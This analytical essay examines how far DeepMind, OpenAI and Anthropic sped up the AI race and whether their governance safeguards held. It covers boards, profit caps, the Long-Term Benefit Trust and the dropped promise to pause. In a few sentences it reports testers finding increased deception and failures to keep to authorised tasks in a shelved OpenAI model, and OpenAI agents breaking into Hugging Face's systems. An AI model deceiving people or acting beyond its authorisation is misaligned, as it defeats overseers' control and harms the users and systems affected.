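Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it the next year to build GPT-1, which attracted little notice. Others could have built such a model. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, points out that training a language model then took only a handful of chips, so a university lab could in theory have made the breakthrough.

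The next steps are harder to imagine at a university. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with. In 2017 he and Paul Christiano had helped develop a safety technique that trains AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, and they needed a better model to try it on. Amodei's team and a colleague, Alec Radford, therefore trained larger and larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The technique later helped make such models usable as products.

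The scaling laws, which four of Anthropic's future founders helped publish in January 2020, let developers estimate how much better a much bigger model would perform before paying to train it. Amodei proposed training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, many people thought this was absurd, and some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. GPT-3 came out later in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

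OpenAI's earlier scaling had also helped it pay for GPT-3. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI, and that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 barely won him over. Microsoft then invested $1 billion, much of which OpenAI spent on Microsoft's computers.

The reactions of OpenAI's rivals to GPT-3 are the best evidence of what they would have done on their own. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Facebook's leaders turned down researchers who asked for similar resources, and large Chinese companies treated such models as one research project among many.

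The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the minds of OpenAI's competitors. Google's managers declared a "code red" and soon merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Meta (formerly Facebook) and Chinese companies began to spend heavily on AI. Hao concludes that before ChatGPT, no company or investor other than OpenAI and its backers, even in Silicon Valley, had been willing to put unlimited sums into scaling.

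Chip sales fit this account. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If sales would have grown only 2.5-fold in 2023 without ChatGPT, the boom brought them forward by about 11 months. But Nvidia's much faster H100 chip was also reaching customers at the time, so ChatGPT was not the only cause of the boom.

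### What other companies would have done

Google had the transformer, the researchers and the computers, and by 2020 Dean was asking for a giant model. His superiors refused that year, but they might have agreed in 2022 or 2023, when chips were better and there were more results from smaller models. Companies outside the leading labs also have plenty of hardware. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading labs.

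These companies also did not need to fear AI to build it. Mark Zuckerberg called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible", according to Astral Codex Ten. Google had a search business to protect, and Chinese companies saw that they could earn back what they spent. These motives make it very likely that such companies would have joined a race at some point, but they are weaker evidence of when, because according to Hao the companies acted on them only after ChatGPT showed that AI could make money. Elon Musk's xAI is even weaker evidence, since it grew out of his quarrel with OpenAI.

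Shane Legg argued more generally that progress does not depend on any one lab. When Patel asked him in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* where AI would have been without DeepMind, Legg replied, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he thought much of the work would have happened "before too long anyway". Researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has had a very similar one.

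Legg has an interest in believing this, though he is right that scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. His point applies better to ideas than to budgets. Many researchers could have thought of a larger transformer, and some at Google and Facebook asked for the means to build one, but few had an employer that would give them 10,000 chips to try it.

### The Claude that Anthropic did not release

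In 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 50 employees, kept the first version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he had worried a release would "kick off an arms race", according to NDTV. The company says it trained the model in the spring, while Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, says training ended in the summer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March. Amodei says that waiting to release Claude was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that it probably cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic did gain something, because many people in the AI safety movement took the decision as proof that it would put safety before money. Amodei thinks that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay.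 He told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

This is the closest thing to a test of whether a lab can slow the race by holding back. But *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah, suggests that the model affected the race even without being released. Four people familiar with the matter said that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Sam Altman then told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and they released ChatGPT in two weeks. OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

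Whether Anthropic slowed the race therefore depends on what one compares its conduct with:

- If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was trained, the chatbot boom might have begun three to eight months earlier than it did. By this comparison, Amodei's "few months" is about right.
- If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would not have heard the rumours and might have kept to March 2023. By this comparison, Anthropic brought the boom forward by about three and a half months, even though it held its own product back.

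Only the second comparison bears on the decision to found the company, and it rests on anonymous accounts and on a date that OpenAI had only considered. OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" and a chat interface, so another rumour or a change of plan could have led to an early launch anyway. Still, the episode shows that a lab that wants to build a powerful model and study it quietly has to keep the model secret as well as unreleased, because a rival that hears about it may hurry.

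Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded to the other's progress. Daily Sabah reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, a powerful update to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, led OpenAI to put more resources into its own.

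Reasoning models may have been a second large acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. OpenAI's being first does not by itself show how far behind the next company was.

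### Estimating an acceleration in months

A simple sum turns a jump in computing power into time. Suppose the computing power used to train the largest models normally grows *g*-fold a year. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of *g*^*t*. A lab that suddenly uses ten times as much as anyone before it has reached the point that the normal trend would reach when *g*^*t* = 10. It is therefore early by

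*t* = ln 10 / ln *g* years

Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at five times a year, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

| Normal growth per year (*g*) | Time gained by a tenfold jump |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.66 years, or 20 months |
| 4.5 | 1.53 years, or 18 months |
| 5 | 1.43 years, or 17 months |
| 6 | 1.29 years, or 15 months |

GPT-3 is the obvious candidate for such a jump, though the match is rough. It had ten times as many parameters as earlier models, but the computing power needed for training also depends on the amount of data. The estimate changes by only five months across Epoch AI's whole interval for the growth rate, so uncertainty about that rate matters little compared with the factors the calculation leaves out.

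One of them is better algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency gains that researchers discover. If, for illustration, those gains normally added a further threefold improvement a year, the combined trend would be fifteenfold a year. A tenfold jump in computing power would then equal ln 10 / ln 15 years of progress, or about 10 months.

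A second omission has the opposite effect, probably making the estimate too low. Epoch AI measured fivefold annual growth while OpenAI and Anthropic were already operating, and their competition probably raised it. If growth without them would have been threefold a year, a tenfold jump would have put OpenAI 25 months ahead of the trend.

The labs may also have raised the growth rate year after year, which adds up differently from a single jump. If computing power grows *g*-fold a year with the labs and would have grown *h*-fold without them, then after *t* years the world is ahead by

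*t* × (ln *g* / ln *h* − 1) years

With *g* = 5, six years of competition would put the world about one year ahead if *h* is 4, and about 2.8 years ahead if *h* is 3. Nobody knows *h*, and even this small difference in its value changes the estimate by almost two years.

These calculations also assume that no rival would have made a similar jump in training compute. If Google had been six months from training a model like GPT-3, OpenAI sped up progress by only six months. The calculations also leave out the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built from models it already had. ChatGPT sped up the race by attracting money and competitors, without a leap in training compute.

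### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The testing group METR has produced the most direct measurement of a lab's speed. Between August and October 2026 a small team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report its main estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025:

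| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. However, METR had no decisive evidence for this estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution.

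If METR is right, AI has made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra reasons that computing power is growing no faster than before, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

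Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump in otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". By contrast, several of Anthropic's future founders published the scaling laws in 2020 for anyone to use.

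These estimates bear on whether Anthropic should have been founded because they set a rough limit on how much progress one recent year could have added. A lab that moves at 1.9 times its old pace for a year makes 1.9 years of progress, which puts it about 11 months ahead of its old trend. A lab moving at 1.4 times its old pace ends up about 5 months ahead. The lower figure may be more accurate for the industry as a whole, because METR warned that the comparatively slow earlier improvement of Anthropic's models could have inflated the main estimate.

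METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its study doesn't measure how much Anthropic sped up the frontier. If AI tools are speeding up OpenAI and Google by as much, the frontier would have advanced almost as fast without Anthropic. But the study's finding makes the founders' early effect on timing more important. Once AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lab that brought the first useful systems forward by a year also brought forward everything that follows from them.

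### The effect of each lab

Hardly any company was trying to build AGI in 2010, so if DeepMind had not been founded, nobody was about to take its place. Yet its direct effect on today's models seems modest. Legg points out that DeepMind did not produce ImageNet, the image-recognition work that drew investors to the field around 2012. It did build AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that he says changed some people's minds, and it could take on bigger projects than most university groups. But DeepMind was following OpenAI when language models took off.

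DeepMind's indirect effect may be much larger than its direct one, because Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to compete with it. DeepMind is less responsible for OpenAI's acceleration of the race if they would have started a lab anyway. Perhaps they would have, since Altman's stated worry was Google, which had a strong AI team apart from DeepMind. The size of DeepMind's indirect effect can't be defensibly estimated in months.

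But DeepMind also had a group working on AGI safety when the subject could damage a researcher's career. Legg told Patel that DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to do the work only part-time for that reason. Legg said he did not know whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities.

The evidence of acceleration is strongest for **OpenAI**, where one to three years seems a reasonable range. The lower end is roughly the time a tenfold jump would save after allowing for better algorithms, and it fits a scenario in which Dean soon persuaded Google's leaders. The upper end assumes that they would have kept waiting for someone else to show there was a market, and that spending on chips would have grown more slowly. Remmelt Ellen's guess of "at least a few years" for a product like ChatGPT is at or beyond the upper end. The true figure could be as low as a few months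 only if Google was about to change its mind in 2020 or soon after, and nothing in Hao's account suggests that it was.

Critics often hold GPT-3 and the scaling laws against Anthropic. That work is fair evidence about the founders' judgement, but they did it at OpenAI, and it would have happened even if they had never left. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, had published the scaling laws, and was ready to continue. Anthropic then spent about three years catching up.

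Anthropic's founding may even have slowed OpenAI for a while. Perrigo reports that seven more OpenAI staff soon followed the founders. Those who left included leading members of the GPT-3 team, who might otherwise have trained its successor sooner. The hurried launch of ChatGPT points the other way, as does Anthropic's progress since late 2025, which has been faster than before and has put it at or near the front of the field. On net, Anthropic could have sped up the race so far by anything from nothing to about a year, with most of any acceleration in the past twelve months.

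Google's internal plans and budgets from 2020 to 2022 would do the most to narrow these ranges, since they would show how close it was to training and releasing a large model before ChatGPT put pressure on it to do so. OpenAI's release schedule from before November 2022 would settle whether March 2023 was a firm plan or only an idea. To narrow the range for the present, METR or a similar group would need to measure OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the same months and in the same way. If only Anthropic had sped up, it would be much harder to argue that others would have taken its place.

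## Whether the founders' safeguards withstood commercial pressure

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of how a movement's own organisation can defeat its purpose. In *Political Parties* (1911) he studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, who preached equality but left decisions to a small group of full-time officials. Michels thought any large party would end up this way because it needs people who can run its finances, newspapers and campaigns. Those people become hard to replace and depend on the party for their living, so they avoid any fight that might break it up, including those it was founded to have. They needn't be corrupt to do this, since they can sincerely believe that protecting the party serves the cause.

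Sociologists call this goal displacement, a term that goes back to Robert Merton's 1940 essay on bureaucrats who treat following the rules as the purpose of their work. In 1955 Sheldon Messinger described an extreme case, the Townsend movement, which had campaigned for generous old-age pensions during the Depression. After the government set up Social Security, the movement's leaders kept the local clubs going with social events and vitamin sales. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that Michels had described only one possible path, and that some movement organisations grow more radical.

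Scholars of charities and social enterprises usually call a move away from an organization's founding purpose "mission drift". Their best-known example is Compartamos, a Mexican lender to poor women that began as a nonprofit, became a company and sold shares to the public in 2007, when its borrowers were paying close to 100% a year in interest and tax. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm later looked for mission drift among small-scale lenders in many countries. They treated a rise in the average loan as a sign that lenders were moving to richer customers, and found no such rise across the industry over 11 years. One notorious case had made drift look more common than it was, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from three AI labs.

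Applied to the labs, goal displacement predicts that a safeguard will give way once it threatens a lab's growth, and that the founders will then explain that growth is what safety requires. The explanation is nearly useless as a test, because founders would say the same thing if it were true. What happened to each safeguard is more informative, and there are four possibilities:

- It held, if it stopped a lab from doing something the lab would otherwise have done.
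- It failed, if somebody tried to use it and others overrode or ignored them.
- The lab rewrote it before it could bind.
- Nobody has tried it.

### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself inside Google

When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, they got Google to accept an ethics board and to promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. In his history of the two companies, Hodson describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control. On paper this was a major concession, since the board could have denied Google the most valuable thing it might get from the purchase. Neither company published the names of the board's members.

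The board's only reported meeting was at SpaceX in 2015. Hassabis came to see it as a betrayal because Musk and Hoffman soon backed OpenAI. To oversee AGI, the board needed members who understood AI and took its dangers seriously, but few people qualified in 2015, and some of them wanted their own lab. Commercial pressure from Google had little to do with the board's failure.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure, of a kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks were over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

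DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power with Alphabet. The lab lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Any other backer willing to spend that much would probably have wanted control too.

Michels's theory doesn't fit the negotiations well. The founders kept pursuing their original aim for years, and failed because the owner refused. The theory fits better in February 2025, when Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis, who had helped to get a similar promise from Google 11 years earlier, signed the announcement with another executive. They explained the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

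### OpenAI's charter and its profit cap

OpenAI's founders avoided DeepMind's problem at first by having no owner. In 2018 the nonprofit published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

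OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions, so the promise remains untested. A test is unlikely because the wording leaves OpenAI to decide whether a competitor is close to AGI and shares OpenAI's values. People who founded a lab because they distrusted the alternatives will seldom judge that a rival qualifies.

A year later OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit (Murray and Andhov 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, but its founders thought AGI might make that happen.

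In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and employees the remaining 47%. Some simplified algebra shows what the nonprofit gave up. Let *V* be everything OpenAI eventually earns for its owners, and let *C* be the most that investors and employees could have received in total under the caps. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old terms, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. It now receives 0.26*V*. The old terms were better for it when

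*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > 1.35*C*

Suppose *C* was $1 trillion. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit gets $325 billion instead of the $250 billion it would have received under the cap. If OpenAI is worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. So the nonprofit gained if OpenAI is moderately successful, but gave up most of its share if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. OpenAI rewrote this safeguard before any investor is known to have reached the limit.

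### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's most important safeguard was the nonprofit board's power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors used it on 17 November 2023, when they fired Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

Nobody disputed the board's legal power to fire Altman. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with almost no staff, while Altman built the same technology at Microsoft, where they had no power. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

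It is less clear whether this was a defeat for safety. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent review found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Trust and safety are hard to separate in a job like Altman's, as they were when the Amodeis left OpenAI. But the directors never told the staff in any detail what Altman had done, so employees could reasonably oppose the decision.

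Even on the reading most favourable to Altman, the safeguard failed. OpenAI's founders gave the board this power so that it could act against the wishes of investors and management. When it did, investors and staff got the decision reversed in less than a week. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed. Loyalty to Altman and the board's mistakes also contributed, but a safeguard that works only when the directors are popular and make no mistakes would offer little protection.

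Robert Michels expected an organization's leaders to drift away from its cause while its members still believed in it. But at OpenAI, the employees stopped the directors when they tried to assert their authority.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Earlier proposals for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring would have turned the nonprofit mainly into a grant-making charity with little say over the business, according to Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed. After nearly a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit instead kept the authority to appoint and remove every director of the company. Because these officials oversee charities, OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit gave the public a representative whom employees and investors could not overrule.

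Under its agreement with California, OpenAI also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee new authority to order changes to safety procedures and stop a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is probably the strongest formal power that anyone outside management holds at any of the three labs. There is no public record of the committee using it against the company's wishes.

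The committee would have to overrule colleagues to do so. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill said that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses each model's risks and makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it.

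Musk asked a court to undo the arrangement and redirect $150 billion to charity, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a business. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims as untimely.

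OpenAI won the case, but the court never decided whether the lab had abandoned its mission. An appeal probably won't settle that either, because Murray and Andhov expect it to focus on when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed. They think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Musk was particularly poorly suited to that role because he owned a competing lab. The attorneys general had no such conflict, but they had already settled on terms they could accept.

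### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that safety standards still constrain OpenAI is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that testers had found more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

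The strong form of goal displacement cannot easily explain why OpenAI gave up a finished model that it had planned to sell within weeks, at a time when it was losing money and trying to win back customers from Anthropic. OpenAI has since said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

Still, customers waited perhaps only a month or two longer for a better model, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also had a commercial reason to hold the first model back. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only the month before. A lab that cared only about revenue might have made the same choice. The decision shows that alignment tests can change OpenAI's release schedule, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if fixing a model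 took a year, or if customers would never notice the flaw.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's nonprofit take on investors and chose a different structure, the public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, described the difference to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. In 2022 Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Musk's very high offer, even if they thought him the wrong owner, because they owed shareholders the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation could consider the public's interests as well.

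Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation put its mission first but does little to make them do it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the mission, so people a dangerous model might harm have no such right.

Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as its main innovation. The trust is designed to have five members with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. It holds Class T shares, which carry votes for directors but no right to profits. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted the trustees to have no financial interest in its success.

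Most accounts of the trust, including the prospectus, credit it with choosing a majority of the seven directors. Ortutay gives a more exact breakdown:

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

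The seventh director could break a tie between the other two groups. No one can remove that director without the same committee's agreement, so the trust cannot replace a majority of the board over the founders' objections. Gadinis also pointed out that the trustees have no say in everyday decisions. If they disliked a decision, they would have to go through the effort of removing directors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

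The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and they win a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Requiring unanimity protects the trust if one founder changes course, but not if all seven do. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned NPR that the two groups could join forces in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few more months of tests.

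The employees could therefore decide the outcome, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. NPR estimated the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, they would together lose about $23 billion. Many joined because they feared AI, and some might side with the trustees for that reason. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive, and they had much less money at risk.

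Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, cites a former employee who told The Verge that the trust had no "meaningful power". The former employee may be right, but no dispute between the trustees and the founders has become public, so the trust is untested in the situation it was created for. Mowshowitz expects it to end up running Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

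### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to train or release. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not meet the required level in time.

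Anthropic has kept to one part of the policy. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so because it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that required them. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says that the old rules led it to build these defences, and that their cost to the company was reasonable.

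The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
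- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The second and third of these are good reasons to expect that Anthropic would one day have had to pause. They are weaker reasons to drop the promise, which was meant for a situation in which the necessary safeguards did not exist. Ambiguous tests don't require a change either, since Anthropic had already shown with ASL-3 that it could act under uncertainty. But stopping work is a much greater sacrifice than adding a filter, and the prospect of it gives a company a strong incentive to decide that its model has not quite reached the threshold.

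Anthropic's main argument, in the new text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The officials Michels described similarly reasoned that their cause needed the organisation. Anthropic's argument may still be correct, if rivals would train the same models a few months later.

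Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It said this would have undermined the policy's spirit, and instead announced what it was giving up. It also made the change before it needed the exemption, acknowledging in the new text that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic replaced the promise with less strict commitments. It now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. The lists differ most for AI that could greatly accelerate research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that even a hostile government could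 not steal or misuse it, and that even the company's own chief executive could not get around the controls on it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, better records and monitoring of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports on the results. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

The gap between the lists already matters because Anthropic said in its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

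Anthropic did add obligations to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to give outside experts a nearly complete copy to criticise in public. It also promised to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations if it was confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same. The Risk Reports help outsiders see problems. When METR reviewed part of one in October 2026, it agreed that the risk from the current models was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Such a finding can embarrass Anthropic, but the company doesn't have to stop because of it.

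People close to Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

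A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said he should hold the company to it. Anthropic itself had encouraged this reading when it revised the policy in October 2024, saying in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

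Karnofsky is right about the policy's text, though the critics are right about what people relied on. Anthropic rewrote the safeguard rather than overriding it in a crisis. But a promise to pause is valuable only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic has now released itself from the promise in the case where pausing would hurt it most, when its rivals keep going. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more revisions between April and July 2026.

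### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure was "novel", that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and that its safeguards might be inadequate. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic still tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Because the founders hold a majority of the votes, ordinary shareholders cannot vote them out for being either too cautious or too reckless. The majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuse such companies from some requirements for independent directors. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and retain staff. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by Tangermann, said that people either have faith in the founders and the trust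 to balance society's interests or they don't.

Each Anthropic founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the first days of trading, but the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These pledges give people less reason to suspect that greed will decide what Anthropic does. They do less to address Michels's concern that even officials who don't get rich can neglect their cause because they think it needs a strong organisation.

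Amodei addressed the worry on the day the shares began trading. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". This is close to the promise Anthropic had removed from its policy nine months earlier, but he made this one in a speech, with no defined trigger, and nobody else has the power to enforce it.

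His best evidence is Anthropic's conduct. The list of costly decisions he gave Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, also includes delaying the Mythos model and clashing with the Department of War. In that dispute, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic accepted the loss of government business, and the risk of losing other customers, in the same weeks that it dropped its promise to pause. A company that put revenue first would have dropped the bans as well as the promise. Anthropic may have treated them differently because a lab that refuses a customer loses money but stays at the frontier, while a lab that paused for long would fall behind.

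### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Whether anyone tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | A panel whose members were never made public | The creation of AGI, by Hodson's account | It held one reported meeting, in 2015 | Failed |
| DeepMind's independence | Google, which had to agree to it | None, because it never took effect | The founders negotiated for years | Failed in 2021 |
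| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | No | Never tried |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI, through its investors' terms | Returns above the limit, up to 100 times the investment | No | Rewritten in 2025 |
| OpenAI board's power over the chief executive | The nonprofit's directors | Their loss of confidence | Yes, in November 2023 | Failed |
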